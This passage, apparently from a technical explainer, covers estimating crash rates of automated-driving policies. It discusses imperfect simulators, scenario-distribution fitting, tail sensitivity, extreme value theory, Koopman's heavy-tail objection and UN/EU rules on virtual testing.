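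*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies this method to robots, using a small set of paired runs and a larger set of simulations. *X4Val* (2026) applies control variates to a driving policy and uses a learned model to predict the policy's performance from a camera image and the car's motion. Its two case studies measure how far the car's planned or simulated position is from the recorded one after three seconds. As in Luo and colleagues' work, the case studies estimate average distances, not crash rates.

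### Why the correction is weak for crashes

For rare crashes, F and G are each 1 or 0, and their correlation is approximately

ρ ≈ P(both crash) / √(μ_real μ_sim)

If the real and simulated crash rates are equal, ρ is the share of real crashes that also happen in the paired simulation, so a correlation of 0.8 would mean that the simulator reproduces 80% of them. If it reproduced the same share but its overall crash rate were ten times the real one, the correlation would be 0.25, and the correction would remove only 6% of the variance.

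Chance makes a high correlation even harder to reach. In the first cut-in example, 1% of close cut-ins ended in a crash and no other scenario did. If the outcome depends on another driver's momentary choice, even a perfect simulator can't predict which close cut-ins will end in a crash. The correlation is then 0.01, so using the simulator reduces the variance by 0.01%. Averaging many simulations of each scenario raises the correlation to 0.1 and the variance reduction to 1%. Doubly robust estimates have the same limitation.

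The tester could rely on the simulator alone here because it has no bias, but can't establish that from the pairs. At a crash rate of one in 100,000, the chance of seeing a crash in 138 real runs is 0.14%. Without a crash, the measured covariance is zero, which makes both β and the estimated crash rate zero regardless of the simulation results. If the tester instead sets β to 1 and no paired simulation crashes either, the estimate equals the simulator's crash rate, including any bias. Its interval can look very narrow because every observed difference was zero.

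Even with a known correlation of 0.8, the tester would need 36 real crashes, instead of 100, for a relative standard error of 10%. The real runs must also come from the release under test, so each release needs new ones. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance, and they leave extreme risks to future work. For now, the method is best suited to graded measures such as following distance, for which a few hundred real runs can be informative.

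### Bounds from a measured gap

Instead of correcting the estimate, a tester can add a safety margin to it. Let F and G now be the real and simulated closest distances, with a crash when the distance reaches zero. For any margin g,

P(F ≤ 0) ≤ P(G ≤ g) + P(G − F > g)

For every real crash, either the simulated car comes within a distance g of crashing, or the simulator overstates the distance by more than g. The tester can estimate the probability of the first case by running as many accelerated simulations as necessary. Estimating the probability of the second requires pairs of real and simulated runs of the same scenario.

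Suppose that in 300 pairs, the simulator never overstated the distance by more than half a metre. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a larger error is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The upper bound on the crash rate therefore can't be lower than about 1%. But 300 real runs without a crash would give the same bound without the simulator.

To get a lower bound, the tester has to assume something about errors nobody has seen. If the simulator's errors followed a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, an error above 0.9 metres would occur about once in a billion runs. The second term would then be negligible, and the bound would be close to the simulated chance of coming within 0.9 metres. The assumption is plausible for small differences in braking, but not for a camera blinded by the sun, where the simulated car may stop ten metres short and the real one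 may not brake at all.

The pairs must also resemble the situations where crashes happen, because errors measured in gentle driving may be much smaller than those during an emergency stop on a wet road. Track tests can include emergency stops, but the bound then depends on how often such stops occur in traffic.

### What UN and EU rules require

Regulators accept simulation as evidence but require manufacturers to show that it is credible. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It sets criteria for assessing a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". A *virtual toolchain* is the set of models and software behind a simulated test. The regulation is in force, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. The European Commission's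 Joint Research Centre has published technical guidance on assessing whether a toolchain is credible.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require validated virtual test environments and monitoring of vehicles in service. As of October 2026, the UN Regulation for type approval was not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, provisionally numbered 185, to the participating countries on 30 July. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

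A companion *Global Technical Regulation* serves countries with other approval systems, such as the United States. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed regulation, which requires manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests and to document a complete *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* adds that, under the draft, manufacturers would have to describe each toolchain's scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, document estimates of numerical error, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in making these duties sound demanding.

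Neither UN text seems to set a maximum simulator bias. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Omitting a limit is reasonable, given how differently simulators work and how hard the bias is to measure for crashes, but it leaves much to the approval authority's judgement. A manufacturer could explain a discrepancy convincingly without knowing how much it changes the crash rate.

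Separate work on virtual testing for vehicle regulations generally is at an earlier stage. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports on a May 2026 workshop where most participants wanted to build on the automated-driving text. They had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainties, what safety margins to require or how to define levels of credibility.

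## What the estimate assumes about how often situations occur

The event rate depends on r(x), the chance of a crash in each scenario, and p(x), how often each scenario occurs. Even a perfect simulator supplies only r, so testers have to estimate p from recorded driving. Because every importance weight in accelerated sampling includes p, any error in p carries over into the estimated rate. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimated rate is meaningful only if the distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated from data.

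### From recordings to a scenario distribution

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the recorded driving into categories, such as cut-ins.
2. Describe each recording in a category by a few parameters, such as speeds and gaps.
3. Count how often each category occurs per hour or per mile. This is the category's *exposure*.
4. Fit a probability density to the parameters, including how they vary together.
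5. Multiply each category's exposure by its average crash probability under that density, and add up the results.

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, applied this to 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a fixed 50-kilometre route. For step 4 they used *kernel density estimation*, which centres a small bell curve on each recording and averages the curves:

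p̂(x) = (1/(N hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

Here N is the number of recordings, d is the number of parameters, K is the bell curve, and h is its width, called the *bandwidth*. They then estimated the crash probabilities by importance sampling, with 10,000 simulations per category. The policy was a simple adaptive cruise control with no human to take over, so its crash rates were very high.

| Category | Recordings | Exposure per hour | Crash probability | Crashes per hour | Relative standard error |
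|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 0.73% | 0.151 | 22% |
| Cut-in | 297 | 4.71 | 0.19% | 0.009 | 75% |
| Slower car ahead | 291 | 4.62 | 0.92% | 0.043 | 56% |

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the fitted densities. The exposures have standard errors of only 6% to 11%, and the uncertainty from the small number of recordings is 11 to 38 times that from the limited number of simulations. A single recording could noticeably change the result. After about 37 hours, the data-collecting car, travelling at 27.9 metres per second, approached a vehicle travelling at 11.5 metres per second. Adding that encounter made the tail of the density heavier and raised the estimated crash rate for situations with a slower car ahead.

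Another approach models traffic as a whole, so that cut-ins and sudden braking arise from the simulated drivers' behaviour. Small errors in that behaviour can accumulate until the simulated cars are too close together or too far apart. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the drivers' action probabilities so that the long-run distribution of traffic states matches the recorded one.

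Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, extended the aim to crashes. They trained a neural network on traffic at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. On its own, the network can produce far too many crashes, because its training data contain so few dangerous moments. When the network predicts a collision, the simulator lets it happen with a set probability for that type of crash, and otherwise uses a second network to steer the cars apart.

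In about 15,000 simulated hours, the cars crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. Yan and colleagues had tuned the acceptance probabilities to the real crash rate and mix of crash types, so this match is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The simulated near misses also closely matched the real ones in distance and timing, which is a better test because the tuning didn't target them directly. The method needs a local crash record, here five years of police reports on crashes between human drivers.

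### Small errors in the tail

In the braking example, severity followed a standard normal distribution and the policy crashed when severity exceeded 4. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than assumed, the crash probability is P(Z > 4/1.1), or 13.8 in 100,000 instead of 3.2, about 4.4 times as high. Accelerated sampling can't reveal the error, because every weight uses the assumed standard deviation.

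The shape of the distribution matters as well as its spread. The last row of the table uses a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution, scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

| True distribution of severity | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 4 (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, as assumed | 15.9% | 2.3% | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| Normal, spread 10% larger | 18.2% | 3.5% | 13.8 in 100,000 |
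| Student's t, same spread | 14.5% | 2.5% | 60 in 100,000 |

The t distribution is within 9% of the normal one at severities of 1 and 2, but it gives 19 times as many crashes. If the tester knew the distribution was normal, about 16,000 recorded braking events would be enough to estimate its mean and spread, and from them the crash rate with a 10% relative standard error. Without knowing the shape, the tester needs recordings from the tail, and there are hardly any.

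Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto distribution, which can have a heavy tail, and an exponential distribution fitted the reciprocal of time-to-collision in their Michigan lane changes almost equally well. The two differed by 0.23% in a standard measure of fit. They chose the exponential for simplicity, but two such distributions can differ greatly in the tail. For example, the probability of exceeding ten times the mean is more than 12 times as high under a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.1 as under an exponential with the same mean.

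Kernel density estimation does not require choosing a shape for the distribution, but its smoothing widens the distribution. If the data have a spread of 1 and the bandwidth is h, the estimate has an average spread of √(1 + h²). A bandwidth of 0.46 therefore produces the same 10% error as before and makes the estimated crash rate 4.4 times too high. This bandwidth is realistic, since a common rule of thumb gives 0.44 for 297 recordings with three parameters. de Gelder and Op den Camp chose their bandwidths by cross-validation instead, but their estimated crash probabilities still fell as they added data, which they suggest may be because the bandwidths shrank.

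The method used to estimate how often situations occur can matter far more than the amount of simulation. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) fitted a kernel density estimate and a normalizing flow to the same 2,916 cut-ins on German motorways. The kernel estimate gave a collision probability roughly 40 times higher than the flow did. The flow generally fitted recordings not used for fitting better, but for the most extreme recordings, the kernel estimate did better when data were scarce and about equally well otherwise. Nobody knows the true collision probability, so the experiment can't show which estimate is closer.

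Testers also have to model how the parameters depend on each other. Zhao and colleagues treated the gap and the time-to-collision as independent at a given speed because their plots showed little connection. Yang and colleagues treated the length of a driver's glance and the strength of braking as independent because they knew of no evidence of a correlation. Weak dependence is hard to see in ordinary data but can matter in the tail. If a crash requires two normally distributed parameters to both be more than 2.5 standard deviations above their means, a correlation of 0.3 makes the crash nearly seven times as likely as it would be if the parameters were independent.

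### Reweighting old runs

A tester who discovers an error in p doesn't necessarily have to simulate again. The old runs came from q, and the outcomes are still valid for the same policy, so only the weights need to change:

w_new(x) = p_new(x) / q(x)

When the spread in the braking example is corrected from 1 to 1.1, the 450 runs from the sampler with mean 4 can be reweighted rather than repeated. They then give an average estimate of 13.8 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of about 9%. De Gelder and Op den Camp used this method to measure the effect of limited data. They drew 1,000 random resamples of their recordings, refitted the density to each, and reweighted the same simulations every time.

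Reweighting fails when the new distribution puts crashes in situations the old sampler rarely drew. If the corrected spread exceeded √2 (about 1.41), the weights in this example would have infinite variance, because the sampler would draw the most extreme braking too rarely. The estimate from 450 runs could still look stable. Reweighting also can't help if the missing condition changes r as well as p. For example, reweighting a run on dry asphalt can't show whether the same car would have stopped on ice.

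### When future driving differs from the log

A density fitted to a driving log describes only the driving in that log, even if the fit is perfect. A new city may contain the same kinds of scenario in different proportions. The Ann Arbor roundabout has about 195 crashes per million miles driven in it, roughly 100 times the national rate for all roads. If the share of miles driven on such roundabouts rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, human drivers would have about 0.4 more crashes per million miles, a fifth of the national rate. A tester can account for this by counting roundabouts on maps and adjusting their share of miles, if drivers behave similarly on the new ones. If local drivers yield less often, the tester also has to change the densities within each category.

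Weather and seasons work the same way when the log contains enough examples. Suppose it rained during 5% of recorded miles but will rain during 15% of future ones, and the policy crashes four times as often in rain. The true crash rate will be 26% higher than the rate estimated from the log. Tripling the weight of rainy runs, and slightly reducing that of dry ones, corrects the estimate. If all the recordings are from summer, reweighting can't correct for snow because there are no snowy runs to weight.

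Selected logs are harder to correct. A company may save recordings only when a driver presses a button or brakes hard, so dangerous moments that the driver never noticed have no chance of being included. Waymo can correct for its own selection of segments because it sets the probabilities, but nobody knows the probability that a driver will press a button. Crash databases are also selective. Yang and colleagues' 44 rear-end crashes came from a database of crashes in Sweden that involved a Volvo and cost more than €4,000 to repair, and all happened on roads with speed limits of at least 70 km/h. These crashes are adequate for comparing sampling methods, but an estimate of how many crashes a braking system would prevent across Sweden would also need crashes with lower repair costs, slower roads and other makes of car.

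Some situations are missing from the log. One way to look for gaps is to measure *coverage*, or how fully a set of scenarios represents what the car will meet. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, sorted over 40,000 kilometres of German motorway traffic into ten categories. About 75% of recorded moments fell into at least one category. In the rest, no other vehicle matched any category. Adding a category for having no car ahead would bring the figure to 100%.

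But two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also cover every moment, and we would learn almost nothing from them. High coverage of the log also doesn't show what the log lacks. Drones recorded this log at six places on German motorways. De Gelder and colleagues leave to future research how closely the conditions a system was designed for match those it will meet.

### When the policy changes what it meets

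Exposure also depends on how the car is driven. If a policy leaves a long gap to the car ahead, other cars will cut in more often. Suppose it meets twice as many cut-ins per mile as the recorded drivers did. A tester who uses the recorded drivers' exposure will then calculate half the true crash rate from cut-ins. The policy isn't necessarily less safe, because the longer gap may make each cut-in less dangerous.

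The parameters within a category have the same problem. De Gelder and Op den Camp describe a cut-in by the gap and the two cars' speeds, but the gap and the tested car's speed partly depend on how the human drove. A cautious policy might have slowed down earlier and never reached some of those starting states. The University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* describes this as a cycle in which the vehicle's actions affect other road users unpredictably, changing the environment it must then interpret.

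Testers can partly avoid the problem by starting each scenario earlier, before the policy's choices have had much effect, or by simulating whole trips. They can also measure how often the target policy meets these situations in its own driving, which is feasible because the situations are much more common than crashes. At the human rate of 4.71 cut-ins an hour, about 85 hours of driving would give 400 cut-ins and a relative standard error of 5%. The driving would have to be in ordinary traffic because, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, people may behave differently around an automated car.

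### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

*Extreme value theory* offers a way to estimate a tail without choosing a distribution for all the data. It uses only observations beyond a high threshold. For many distributions, the amount y by which an observation exceeds the threshold approximately follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far observations typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail falls. The tail is heavy if ξ is positive and ends at a fixed value if ξ is negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

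*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses this distribution instead of kernel density estimation to find the range of scenario parameters that counts as reasonably foreseeable under a UN regulation. It sets the range by limiting the probability of anything outside it. A tester who measures how close each encounter came to contact can use the same mathematics to extrapolate from near misses to crashes.

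Suppose that in 100,000 miles a car passes within 2 metres of another moving vehicle 200 times, without a crash. The excess y is 2 metres minus the closest distance, so a crash occurs when y reaches 2 metres. If the fit gives σ = 0.25 metres and ξ = 0, the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. The estimated crash rate is then 0.67 per million miles.

The estimate is very sensitive to the shape parameter ξ, which has a standard error of about 0.07 with 200 near misses. If σ stays the same, a ξ of 0.1 raises the rate to 5.6 crashes per million miles, and a ξ of −0.1 lowers it to about one crash in 5 billion miles. If ξ is −0.125 or below, the fitted tail ends before contact and the calculated crash rate is zero. When the errors in both parameters are included, one standard error changes the estimated rate by roughly a factor of six in either direction. Reducing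 the relative standard error of the rate to 10% would take about 64,000 near misses, and a log with that many would contain about 21 crashes. Counting crashes directly would take 100 crashes to reach the same precision, so in this example the method needs about a fifth as much driving.

This calculation assumes that crashes are more severe versions of the near misses. That is plausible for a car that tends to brake slightly late, but not for one blinded by the sun, which may hit another car at full speed without any earlier near misses of this kind. The best check would be to predict a crash rate from near misses and compare it with the actual rate at the same place. The Ann Arbor roundabout would suit this test because both vehicle tracking data and police crash reports exist for it, though Yan and colleagues used them to build a simulator.

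### Koopman's heavy-tail objection

All of these methods need data on the kinds of event that cause crashes. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that much of the danger may come from kinds that nobody has seen. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds, in both of which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles:

| | First world | Second world |
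|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Far more than before, with luck | 1.01 million |

In the second world, a billion miles of testing and a thousand successful repairs make the car only 1% safer. On this basis, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail of real-world surprises could prevent developers from making a car safe by driving it and fixing each failure. An accelerated sampler built from the log would do no better.

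After a billion miles, the 3/n rule limits the rate of any one unseen kind of situation, chosen in advance, to about 0.003 occurrences per million miles. This doesn't resolve the objection, because the unseen kinds together still occur about once per million miles.

Koopman's worlds are illustrations, and his slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". Some actual failures involve common situations. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses, which are too common for the industry to class as edge cases. How heavy the tail is also depends on the policy as well as the world, because one general skill can deal with many kinds of surprise. A car that brakes for any large object in its lane doesn't need to have encountered a mattress there before.

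#### Estimating what hasn't been seen

A log can provide some evidence about which world the car is in. de Gelder and Op den Camp suggest treating missing scenario categories as an *unseen species problem*, like estimating how many species live in a forest from those caught so far. A classic tool for such problems is the *Good–Turing estimate*:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

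where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The reasoning is that if each observation in turn were treated as the latest one, it would be new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log.

Both of Koopman's worlds produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. In the first, almost no kind of surprise appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. In the second, about 990 kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 99%, and fixing every known kind would leave about 0.99 surprises per million miles. The log is therefore enough to tell the two worlds apart, but not to identify the remaining surprises.

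The result depends on which situations count as the same kind. If a dog and a deer in the road both count as "animal", there will be fewer single sightings than if each species counts separately. The right division depends on whether fixing one failure would also fix the other, which engineers may not know until they try. The estimate also applies only to future driving that resembles the log.

#### Bounds that allow for a wrong distribution

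A *distributionally robust bound* is the highest crash rate under any scenario distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one. If the tester measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and allows a maximum of ρ, the bound is the largest m that satisfies

m ln(m/μ) + (1 − m) ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)) ≤ ρ

where μ is the crash probability under the assumed distribution. In the braking example, the normal distribution with a 10% larger spread lies at a divergence of 0.0097. Setting ρ to this value gives a bound of about 278 in 100,000, or 88 times the assumed rate, although the larger spread raises the rate only 4.4-fold. The bound is so high because the permitted distributions include one that moves probability directly into the crashes and leaves everything else in its usual proportions.

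A tester can lower the bound by allowing only plausible changes, such as spreads up to 10% larger, but the bound then holds only for those changes. The data can't fully determine the right ρ, because two distributions with a small divergence can still differ greatly in the tail.

This type of bound doesn't cover situations to which the assumed distribution gives zero probability, because any distribution that includes them is infinitely far from the assumed one. A simpler bound can cover them. No situation has a crash probability above 1, so the total crash rate is at most the rate from known kinds of situations plus the frequency of unknown kinds. Estimates of how often unseen situations occur can supply the second term. This bound will often be much too high, because a competent policy handles most unfamiliar situations safely.

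#### Monitoring after deployment

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider a different reply, in which the developer monitors the deployed fleet closely and responds to each near miss before a similar situation can cause harm. Suppose that in the second world each kind of surprise causes harm once in 100 billion miles but a near miss once in a billion. If the developer detects every near miss and fixes its cause at once, about 36% of the kinds remain after a billion miles, compared with 99% if fixes follow only harmful events. Driving a billion miles would take nearly five years at Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, and the roads, the traffic and the software would all change during that time.

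Koopman and colleagues point out that rare situations may also be correlated. A power cut could switch off hundreds of traffic lights at once, so that a whole fleet meets the same unfamiliar situation within minutes. There would then be too little time after the first near miss to protect the other cars.

Remote assistance, in which a person advises a car that can't resolve a situation, might help before engineers have found a fix. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls it the "unlikely hero" of the problem, but says that the industry needs to get serious about how effective it is. It can work only when the car detects that it needs help and can wait safely for an answer, as when it is stopped at a dead traffic light. It can't help a car that has mistaken a lorry for open sky, because the car doesn't detect the problem and can't safely wait for advice.
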